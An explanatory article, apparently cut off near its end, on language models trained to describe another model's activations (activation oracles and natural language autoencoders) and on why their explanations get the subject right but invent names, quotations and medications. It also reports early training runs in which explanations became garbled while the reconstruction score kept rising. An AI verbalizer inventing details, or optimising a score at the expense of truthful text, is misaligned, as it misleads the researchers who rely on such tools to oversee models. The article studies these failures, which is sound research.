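# Invented details in model-written explanations of neural activations

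## How a language model is made to describe another model's activations

A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces any text. Since 2024, several groups have built language models that take such a list as input and describe its contents in prose, hoping to learn things about a model that its own output does not reveal. The descriptions usually get the subject of the text right but often get names, numbers, quotations and events wrong, largely because of how researchers build the describing models and what they reward during training.

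### What an activation is

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "The ferry to Bergen leaves at noon." becomes roughly *The*, *ferry*, *to*, *Bergen*, *leaves*, *at*, *noon* and the full stop. Each token starts as a fixed vector, its embedding, so *ferry* begins with the same numbers here as in any other sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, and what it adds can depend on the vectors at earlier positions.

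Halfway through the model's layers, the vector at *Bergen* may therefore carry more than the name, such as the fact that Bergen is a destination, that a ferry goes there, and that the text looks like travel information. Two tokens later, the vector at the word *at* has to support a guess about the time of day that comes next, such as *noon* or *eight*. It cannot reflect that the text actually says *noon*, because information in these models flows only from left to right.

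An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so an eight-token sentence in a model with thirty layers yields 240 activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, each activation is a list of 1,536 numbers, according to the model card *Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*. The numbers are unlabeled, and usually no single number stands for "ferry" or "Norway". Whatever the vector encodes is spread over many numbers, so a person can't tell what it encodes by looking at the list.

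The simplest reader is a probe, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines as a freshly fitted linear decoder. A researcher collects activations from texts with a known property, such as past or present tense, and fits a weighted sum of the activations' numbers to separate the two groups. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at the start. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, it learns a dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation as a weighted combination of a few of them, and researchers then work out what each vector, or feature, seems to stand for.

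Probes and sparse autoencoders both limit what a researcher can find. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in its account of activation oracles that every new property needs a new probe, and that a sparse autoencoder can only express an activation in terms of a fixed set of concepts. A verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it, can use any words in English.

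*Patchscopes* (2024) and *SelfIE* (2024) put activations into the prompt of a copy of a model that had no special training for the task, and let it describe them. Later that year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA trained a model to describe activations, using what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls activation–question–answer triplets.

### Putting a vector where a word should be

A language model first converts each input token into a vector. An activation is also a vector, so it can take the place of a token's vector. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model (the model whose activations are under study), so its internal vectors have the same length as the activation.

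Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do it as follows. Suppose a researcher wants to ask about three activations from layer 18. The prompt gives the layer number, then three placeholder tokens (plain question marks), then a question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive. The verbalizer processes this prompt in the normal way through its second layer. At each placeholder position $i$ there is now some vector $h_i$ of the verbalizer's own, and the procedure adds the target model's activation $v_i$ to it:

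$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The fraction rescales the activation to length 1, and the factor in front of it then gives the activation the same length as the vector already at that position. This keeps the direction of $v_i$ but discards its original length. The remaining layers then process $h_i'$ as usual.

LatentQA overwrote the verbalizer's own vectors at the placeholder positions. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, those vectors grew longer during training, before reaching the injection point. They grew about twentyfold with injection after the first layer and about 100,000-fold with injection after the second. Adding a vector of matched length instead fixed this. Adding does not seem to be the only workable choice, since for Claude Haiku 3.5 the same team replaced the vector after the first layer and scaled the new one by a constant.

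The other main design injects the activation even earlier, before the first layer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a fixed prompt that asks for four or five text snippets describing a vector. The scaled activation replaces the embedding of one special token in the prompt. In their open models, the scaling constant is well above the length of a typical embedding. They guess that a large vector passes through the early layers mostly unchanged and reaches the depth where the verbalizer's weights can use it. They say they have not studied this carefully, although the verbalizer is sensitive to the constant.

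From here on, the verbalizer generates text like any other language model. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample at temperature 1, which means the software draws each token with the probability the verbalizer assigned it, instead of always taking the most likely one. Two runs on the same activation can therefore produce different descriptions.

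The verbalizer never receives the sentence about the ferry. It receives one vector, or a few, and an instruction. Everything in the paragraph it writes must come from those vectors or from what its weights make likely.

### Activation oracles: learning from known answers

An untrained copy of the target model is bad at describing activations, so the verbalizer needs training examples. An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds.

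The smallest set, 64,000 examples, comes from LatentQA. In each conversation, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) tells the assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and it learns to reproduce an answer that another model wrote with access to the system prompt. Another 336,000 examples recast seven existing classification datasets as yes/no questions about, for example, whether a film review is positive, whether a statement is true, or which tense a verb is in.

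The remaining 600,000 examples need no questions or labels. The researchers take activations from a stretch of web text or chat and train the oracle to predict the tokens just before or just after that stretch. The paper's main text gives the length of the predicted passage as 1 to 20 tokens, while the appendix gives it as 1 to 50. Because any text will do, this part of the training data can grow almost without limit.

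Training on all three is standard supervised learning, which raises the probability of the reference answer. For the open models, the team trained only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor. The activations came from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model, so that one oracle could work at several depths.

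Predicting nearby text proved to be useful training in itself. On Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues compared two training mixtures of 400,000 examples each, one with no context prediction and one with 60 percent. The second did better on most of their tests, even though it contained far fewer questions and answers, and the full set of a million examples did better still. An oracle of this kind therefore spends most of its training guessing the words that stood next to an activation, which is good practice at extracting information from vectors but also at writing specific, plausible text on limited evidence.

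Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the scheme works only where researchers already know a correct answer. Researchers know what the system prompt was and what the next twenty tokens were, but they do not know what else the activation held, so nobody can write reference answers about that.

### Natural language autoencoders: learning from a round trip

Because there are no reference explanations to compare against, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) tests an explanation by whether the activation can be rebuilt from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA as three copies of one model. The target model stays frozen and supplies activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into an explanation. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and returns an estimate of the activation.

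The reconstructor is the target model cut off after layer $l$, the layer that the activations come from. It reads the explanation inside a short fixed prompt and outputs its layer-$l$ vector at the last token. Because this vector comes from reading an explanation rather than the original text, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts it into an estimate of the original activation.

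Write $h$ for an activation, $V$ for the verbalizer, $z$ for an explanation sampled from it, and $R(z)$ for the reconstructor's estimate. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \| h - R(z) \|^2 \right]$$

Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the scoring rescales both vectors to length 1 before comparing them. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on their directions.

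A raw distance is hard to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\| h - \bar{h} \|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over the whole corpus. The denominator is the error of a baseline that returns $\bar{h}$ whatever the explanation. This baseline scores 0, and a perfect reconstructor scores 1. If the baseline's error were 0.6 and the NLA's error 0.18, the FVE would be $1 - 0.18/0.6 = 0.7$.

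Training cannot start from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never processed a mid-layer activation in place of a word embedding and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, which is ordinary supervised training on a stand-in task. They cut text snippets off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last remaining token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarizes the text up to that point, using a prompt about what a language model would be attending to there. One sample snippet, from an article on Korean court history, breaks off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Its summary covers the formal chronicle style, the cabinet meeting expected next, and the unfinished title. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

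The warm start alone typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, so a summary of the preceding text, written by a model that never had access to the activation, already accounts for about a third of the variance. The warm start also sets the format of the explanations. The summaries are short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the NLA's explanations keep that format to the end of training.

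The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. In each step, the verbalizer samples explanations for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor estimates the activations from them. The reconstructor then takes one step of ordinary regression towards the true activations. The verbalizer affects the reconstruction error only through the words it samples, so training instead uses the negative of that error as its reward. For the open models, the verbalizer samples a group of explanations per activation, and training makes those that score above their group's average more likely. A KL penalty also discourages the verbalizer's word probabilities from drifting too far from those of a reference model.

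Nothing in the loss requires an explanation to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and credit the warm start and the KL penalty with keeping the text in plain English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers' output became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

With both safeguards in place, the FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs the team evaluated on three Claude models. On the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. Outsiders can get similar figures. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports a rise from 53 to about 78 percent over 800 steps. These numbers come from different models, layers and text collections, so small differences between them mean little.

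Most independent work uses ready-made pairs of verbalizer and reconstructor. *NLA Models*, kitft's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes pairs for Llama-3.3-70B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen pair uses the output of Qwen2.5-7B's twentieth block and reaches an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, according to its model card, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything. The explanation was five short paragraphs. They described playful children's verse and a joke being set up, proposed several ways the next line might go, and mentioned a rabbit in every one. The model's own second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

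## The pattern: right subject, wrong names

The explanation was right about the rabbit, but it also contained a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence about painting in a white jacket, neither of which appears in the prompt. Verbalizers are usually right about the gist of a text (its general subject, genre or intent) but often wrong about details (particular names, numbers, quotations, events or relations). A fluent, confident claim with no basis in what the verbalizer is explaining is a confabulation, which many papers call a hallucination.

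### From theme to exact detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the pattern in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on text resembling a language model's pretraining data, such as a passage about Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the checkable claims and judged how specific each one was and whether the passage supported it.

The least specific claims describe a theme, such as historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. More specific claims name an entity, such as Jungjong, a Joseon king. The most specific claims give exact details, such as an alleged quotation. The passages supported claims about themes more often than claims about exact details.

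Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For a passage on Korean records, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which does not appear in the text. That is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the court's official chronicle, and probably the first source anyone would expect in a text on this subject. An explanation can also name a king of the right dynasty whom the text never mentions.

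Errors like these are easy to miss. A reader who knew the passage was about Korea would notice a French king at once, but would have to check the passage to see that a Korean king was the wrong one.

Haiku 4.5 sometimes misjudges a claim, although the team considers it generally reliable. The analysis also leaves out claims about the target model, such as what it is planning, because they can't be checked against the input text. An NLA that invents sources and kings may well invent plans too, but we can't infer how often from its error rate on claims about the text.

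More training does not seem to fix the problem. In the Claude NLAs, false claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Under the standard training recipe, explanations became more useful for predicting the target model's behavior, but they also contained more and more unsupported details. The two groups used different models and different judges, so it is hard to say whether the rate generally stays flat or rises with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that their extensions to the method reduced the number of false claims.

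Denamganaï used a different test and also found that NLA explanations convey a conversation's subject more reliably than its details. A monitor model had to use the explanations to pick out the true account of a conversation from a set that included eight false ones. When the false accounts described other activations, the true account won every comparison. When they were fluent accounts of the same conversation with one, two or four claims falsified, the true account won only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

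### Ten patients and their names

The clearest numbers come from verbalizers that answer questions. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) started from notes that medical examinees had written about ten fictitious patients. A language model rewrote each note as one sentence giving the patient's name, age, sex and main complaint, and usually one other finding. The researchers kept 25 sentences per patient, 250 in total. One describes Ms. Montgomery, a 44-year-old woman with irregular periods for three years and increasing hot flashes.

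Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed each sentence, and every verbalizer received a single activation from its last token. Zhao and colleagues compared an activation oracle, LatentQA, and the Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV), which adds a small network that converts activations into a form the verbalizer can use. They retrained all three on questions and answers about short texts, including news, encyclopedia entries, scientific writing and chat requests. The clinical sentences were a new kind of text for all three.

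The team asked the same questions about every patient, such as "What is the patient's name?" As a baseline, they also collected answers given with no context. The figures for complaint and finding are average scores from a judge model on a 0–100 scale, and the rest are percentages of cases.

| | UAV | Activation oracle | LatentQA | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex correct | 100 | 99 | 100 | 70 |
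| Age within two years | 32 | 33 | 39 | 20 |
| Main complaint | 46 | 52 | 50 | 11 |
| Further finding | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Name correct | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Name invented | 87 | 99 | 90 | 0 |

The near-perfect results on sex are less impressive than they look, because answers given without any context were already right 70 percent of the time. Giving the same answer every time would achieve that score if seven of the ten patients share a sex. Having only ten patients weakens the whole test, since 25 sentences about the same person are far from 25 independent trials. Still, the verbalizers clearly got some information about the complaint from the activation. They beat the baseline only somewhat on age and hardly at all on the further finding.

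When a name was called for, the verbalizers gave one in 95 to 100 percent of cases, but few of those names were correct and the rest were invented.

The scoring slightly overstates the invention rate because Zhao and colleagues counted initials and placeholders as invented names. In two of their three published examples, the oracle's answer was "NAME_1", which looks like a tag from chat data with masked names, and nobody would mistake it for a patient's name. Other answers were more believable. UAV and LatentQA both called Ms. Montgomery "Ms. Smith". Another patient, a 17-year-old with chest pain, was actually named Smith, but UAV called him "Paul St. John" and LatentQA called him "Mr. A".

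The further findings went wrong in a similar way. Mrs. Wicks, 67, had trouble sleeping after her son's death, and her sentence includes no medication. UAV's answer was sertraline and the oracle's was citalopram, both antidepressants, so these inventions at least fit her situation. LatentQA's answer was warfarin, a blood thinner. For the 17-year-old, all three verbalizers gave warfarin, although his sentence includes no medication either. The question may have encouraged this by listing medication first in "medication, associated symptom, or history finding."

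Several verbalizers can agree on a false detail. All three also gave Mrs. Wicks a name beginning with G. UAV produced "Mrs. GD", and the other two produced "Mrs. G". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the letters can be decoded from the activation, even though they do not match her name.

AVPO, the verbalizer that Zhao and colleagues propose, invented names less often. It usually left the name out, and it invented one in at most 10 percent of cases.

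### When the subject is wrong too

Verbalizers also get the gist wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested the same three on 250 harmful requests, asking what the user wanted. They averaged 54 to 66 out of 100, well above the no-context score of 7 but far from reliable. One request was for a podcast script about why women are inferior to men. LatentQA's answer was "points on why women are better than men", which keeps the subject and reverses the claim. The oracle's answer was points for the user to discuss with their wife about getting a dog.

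*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike their training data. An informal write-up of the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives two examples. While the target model worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a problem about melting ice cubes, the oracle's answer was about the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens.

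Even in these answers, the oracle seems to have recovered the type of problem but lost what the problem was about. Rearranging the letters of "BANANA" is a standard exercise in counting arrangements, and the hens belong in a word problem of some kind. Whether that counts as getting the gist right depends on what the researcher wants to know. The answer about the plates would help someone checking whether the model is doing combinatorics, but not someone trying to find out what the user asked.

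Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an oracle from the Opus 4.6 NLA, and it made a larger error. When they asked about the target model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle explained why users choose "C4YOURSELF" as a memorable brand name. This answer is hard to call correct even at a very general level. The team considers invented answers from oracles harder to interpret than those from NLAs, because an oracle can build its invention around the question, while an NLA receives no question.

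Oracles can also avoid being wrong by being vague. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted on March 9, 2002. The description "an award ceremony was held" is true but omits almost everything, while one that named a different host would be informative but false. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be disproved, and confidently invented specifics when the researchers pushed for them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Adam Karvonen, who led the original work on activation oracles, identify the same two problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

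An oracle can lower its error rate by being vague, which complicates any measurement of its accuracy. A question with a single correct number prevents this. The researchers gave the target model arithmetic problems and asked the Qwen3 oracles to predict the answer before the model had produced any of it. The oracles gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was. They did better when the researchers supplied several plausible reasons why a model had changed course in its reasoning, so that the oracles only had to choose one and didn't have to come up with the details.

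### When a detail is right

One result from Zhao and colleagues seems to contradict the pattern. In their main test, they asked one question about the gist and one about a detail for each of 1,560 texts of the same kinds as the training data. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three question-trained verbalizers scored 47 to 53 out of 100 on details and only 38 to 45 on gist.

The two kinds of question are not equally hard, though. One text is a request for a diagnostic quiz about students' use of social media. Its detail question, "What type of questions should the quiz include?", reveals that the text involves a quiz. Its gist question, "What is the text mainly focused on?", contains no such hint, and the judge's instructions were to give no points for a generic answer or a wrong topic. Some of the "detail" questions also asked about theme or tone. The test therefore shows how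 much a helpful question can raise a score, not that verbalizers recover details better than themes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLA explanations sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. The couplet about the carrot is a more interesting example of a correct detail, because the detail was not in the input.

The explanation got the genre right. It included the line "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it", which is close to the couplet's first line but not a quotation. It also mentioned a request for help with rhymes, which had no basis in the prompt, like the heading and the white jacket. Its last paragraph wrongly gave "rabbit" as the final token before the line break. The line ends in "grab it", but "rabbit" was the rhyme the model was about to write.

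The model did later write "rabbit", and earlier research had found Claude Haiku 3.5 planning this rhyme at the end of the first line. These findings make the explanation credible but don't prove it. A verbalizer could infer "rabbit" from the carrot in the poem and the line ending in "grab it", without finding any plan in the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether they could change the rhyme by editing the explanation. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout, and left the rest alone. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

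$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{mouse}}) - R(z_{\text{rabbit}})$$

Here $z_{\text{rabbit}}$ is the original explanation and $z_{\text{mouse}}$ the edited one. They then added this difference to the target model's real activation $h$ at the line break and let the model continue:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One new second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

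The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation entirely with the reconstruction from the edited explanation, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where the earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter more at another layer, or may be spread over several tokens.

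The result has another possible explanation. The edited text contains "mouse" and "house", so adding $\Delta$ might make the model more likely to write them anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to a separate experiment in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation made a model switch from even numbers to odd ones. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, and that "rabbit" in the explanation reflects this.

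The experiment supports only one word in the five-paragraph explanation. The invented heading and the white jacket appear in both versions of the text, so most of their effect should cancel out when the researchers subtract one reconstruction from the other. They had some reason to pick "rabbit" in advance, since they read explanations for themes and repeated information, and "rabbit" appears in every paragraph while the white jacket appears in one.

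### Labels written from example texts

Language models explained other models' internals before verbalizers existed, but from different evidence. To label a neuron (a single unit in a network) or a sparse autoencoder feature, researchers collect many passages in which it is active and give them to a language model, which writes a short description of what the passages share. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, still describe this as the standard method.

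A 2024 post by the research group EleutherAI shows how the labelling model receives its evidence. Markers surround the active words in each passage, so for one feature the model gets "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", each in its sentence. The model has little need to guess at names or quotations, because the actual words are in its prompt. The hard part is working out which property of those words matters.

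EleutherAI describes two ways a label can fail, neither of which involves an invented word. Its example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only the word "stop" is too broad, because it also covers passages where the feature is inactive. A label that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

The choice of examples affects a label's scope. When EleutherAI gave the labelling model only the passages with the strongest activations, the labels were too narrow to cover the weaker ones. Scope is hardest to get right for these weaker activations, at the edge of a feature's range, and Paulo and Belrose found that they are also harder for people to interpret. The two researchers tried to pick the odd one out from four passages in which a feature was active and one in which it was not. They succeeded 78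 percent of the time when the four came from the strongest activations and 64 percent on average, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

Labels can also fail to capture what a feature does. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on an assortment of function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern, and that makes the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next. A labelling model that works only from the passages would miss this effect, because the feature is about what comes next rather than the words it is active on.

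Neither EleutherAI nor Paulo and Belrose count how often labels have the wrong scope or contain invented names, so the claim that scope is the typical problem is a plausible inference from how researchers produce labels. Researchers can also test a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, then checking the predictions against the model's activations. They cannot test the NLA explanation of the carrot couplet this way, because it concerns one activation from one prompt and there are no further cases to check its claims against.

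## What makes a claim in an explanation false

Whether a claim is false depends on what it is meant to describe, which could be the text the target model has read, the activation itself, or what the model does with the activation. For example, the "rabbit" in the explanation of the carrot couplet was wrong about the text but right about the coming rhyme.

### Text, activation and use

A claim is easiest to check against the text. A claim is supported if the text states or entails it, and anyone who has the text can verify this.

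A claim can also be true of the activation, meaning that the vector contains the information whether or not the text stated it. Nobody can check this directly, which is why Anthropic scores explanations by how well the activation can be reconstructed from them.

Even information in the activation may have no effect on what the model does next. To find out, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an earlier experiment as their standard. In it, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using "Texas" to get its answer.

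Denamganaï makes nearly the same distinctions, separating truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the whole process, such as what the model plans. Only truths about the input can be checked against the transcript. The false accounts in Denamganaï's test all contradicted the transcript, so the near-chance results described earlier come from the kind of claim that is easiest to check.

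Two versions of a multiple-choice test show the difference between a question about the text and a question about use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from transcripts of about 30 questions in which a black square marked either the correct option every time or an incorrect option every time. They tested whether the NLA's explanations revealed which kind of option the square marked, which is a fact about the text.

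Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 questions, with the square on the correct option in the first 30 and on a wrong one in the last. They kept cases where the model got the last question wrong, and asked it again without the square. The square had misled the model if it now answered correctly, and had made no difference if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each type. The square marks a wrong option in every case, so a correct description of the text cannot separate the two types. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the NLA recipe helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

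A claim can be true by one of the three standards and false by another, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model reads a long passage in British spelling about the arrests of 1519 at the Korean court. The passage refers to the ruler only as "the king" and breaks off just before naming him. The king was Jungjong, and the model is about to write his name. In the table, we assume that we somehow know everything about the activation at the passage's last word.

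| Claim in the explanation | Supported by the text | In the activation | Used for the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is about the Korean court | yes | yes | yes |
| The passage uses British spelling | yes | yes | no |
| An official named once, 800 words earlier, was war minister | yes | no | no |
| The king is Jungjong | no | yes | yes |
| The writer's first language is Japanese | no | yes | no |
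| The passage quotes the king's diary | no | no | no |

These six rows are all the possible combinations, because a model cannot use information from an activation that does not contain it. The model can still use information from activations at other positions, so information about the war minister could influence a later word even though a verbalizer reading only the last activation would have no access to it.

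Some of the rows correspond to real cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but the model still answered 491. They then made an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph included a feature for the tool's result, but a feature for an answer the model had worked out earlier contributed more. An explanation that mentioned 492 would therefore be right about the text and the model's internal state, but it would be wrong if it presented 492 as the source of the answer.

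Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests concerned the writer's first language. They used 849 English essays by writers with nine first languages, and removed any essay that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B to name the writer's first language, wording the question 32 ways. With almost every wording, it guessed better from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the essay. The verbalizer never had the essay, so this information must have come through the activations. A judge with only the essay might still mark "the writer is Japanese" as unsupported, even where it is correct. It is unknown whether Qwen uses this information to choose its next word, although Bazzani and Mossing picked attributes that could plausibly help with that.

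### A king the text never names

Jungjong is the hardest case in the table, partly because whether the claim is false depends on its wording. "The text mentions Jungjong" is false, but "the next word is probably Jungjong" is a correct prediction. An explanation may also include the name in a heading or an invented quotation, with no sign of whether it is meant to describe the text or predict the next word.

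The warm start encourages this mixture. In their prompt for the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked for both the words expected next and the patterns in the text that make them likely, with examples from the text where relevant. The short paragraphs in the resulting summaries mix words from the text with words that might come next, and the verbalizer learns to do the same. The word "rabbit", given as the last word of the couplet's first line, may well be a forecast that ended up in a sentence about the text.

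The verdict can also depend on background knowledge. The passage gives the country and the year, from which a historian could identify the king. A judge model that knows Korean history might therefore accept "the king is Jungjong" as entailed by the text, while a stricter or less knowledgeable one would reject it.

The verbalizer could also extract only "Korean court, 1519" from the activation and add the name from its own background knowledge, in which case the claim would not be true of the activation either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this kind of inference the most worrying possibility, since an explanation could then describe something that is not in the activation.

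A forecast can be checked against what the target model goes on to write. When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to make fewer false claims, their judge checked statements about the text against the text itself, and forecasts against four continuations of up to 40 tokens each, sampled from the target model. The judge would credit a prediction of Jungjong if the name appeared in the continuations. That wouldn't prove the name was in the activation, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target model and could make the same guess on its own.

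Checking an explanation against the text alone can miss signs of what the model will do next. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one prompt that received a Russian answer, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations referred to the coming language well before the switch and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

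The claim that a prompt's writer is a native Russian speaker may have no support in the English text, and it may have been untrue of the user. Judged against the text, it would count as a confabulation. Yet these claims led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

### Counting unsupported claims

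Researchers mostly measure published error rates against the text, because it is the only standard they can apply to thousands of claims. Lek and colleagues do this in their evaluation, and score usefulness and writing quality separately. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, does all three kinds of scoring, but receives different material for each.

To judge support, it receives the explanation and the text up to the activation. It splits the explanation into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be true or false on their own. It labels a claim supported if the text states or entails it, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and unsupported if neither applies. For the first two labels it must quote the evidence. With $S$, $C$ and $U$ as the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims, the share that fails is

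$$\text{assertion risk} = \frac{C + U}{S + C + U}$$

Lek and colleagues also measure what share of the explanation's tokens these failed claims take up, which they call confabulated token coverage.

The model judges usefulness from only the explanation, a question, and the possible answers. It judges the writing from the explanation alone, counting instances of unclear wording, contradiction, and needless repetition.

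The example comes from an NLA for a Qwen model. The source is a single sentence that gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The explanation describes a final clause about his actual full name, but gives the name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". It ends by predicting a full stop or a continuation.

The support judge marked the invented names as contradicted because the source gives a different one. The writing judge, which did not see the source, also flagged them because the explanation contradicts itself about the man's name. Suppose the support judge counts each of the three names as one claim and accepts a fourth claim, that the clause gives someone's real name. The assertion risk is then 3/4, or 75 percent. This calculation leaves out the prediction about the full stop.

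This explanation could still be useful, because someone who had only the explanation would know that the text gives a person's real name. Two of the invented surnames end much like "Grizzell". Perhaps the activation encodes part of the spelling, though a single example can't establish that.

Lek and colleagues applied the evaluation to four NLAs that Anthropic had released and three that they trained themselves using the same method.

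| NLA | Classification accuracy | True continuation chosen | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, released | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, released | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 79.7 | 97.6 | 83.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 84.2 | 96.2 | 77.8 | 44.2 |
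| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 77.5 | 96.0 | 81.3 | 41.5 |

In each of these NLAs, more than three quarters of the claims about the text fail. Yet a judge given only the explanation answers about four in five classification questions correctly and nearly always picks the true continuation. These results are compatible because the classification questions cover properties such as topic, sentiment, tense and language, and an explanation can convey most of these even if it gets every name wrong. In the continuation test, the judge chooses from ten passages of 32 tokens, and knowing the subject may often be enough to pick the right one.

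Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test that the subject alone cannot solve. They paired similar sources that call for opposite answers to the same question. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question could be who lent the book. The judge answers once with the right explanation, $z_{\text{matched}}$, and once with the explanation of the other source, $z_{\text{hard}}$. The score compares the probabilities that it gives to the correct answer $y$:

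$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

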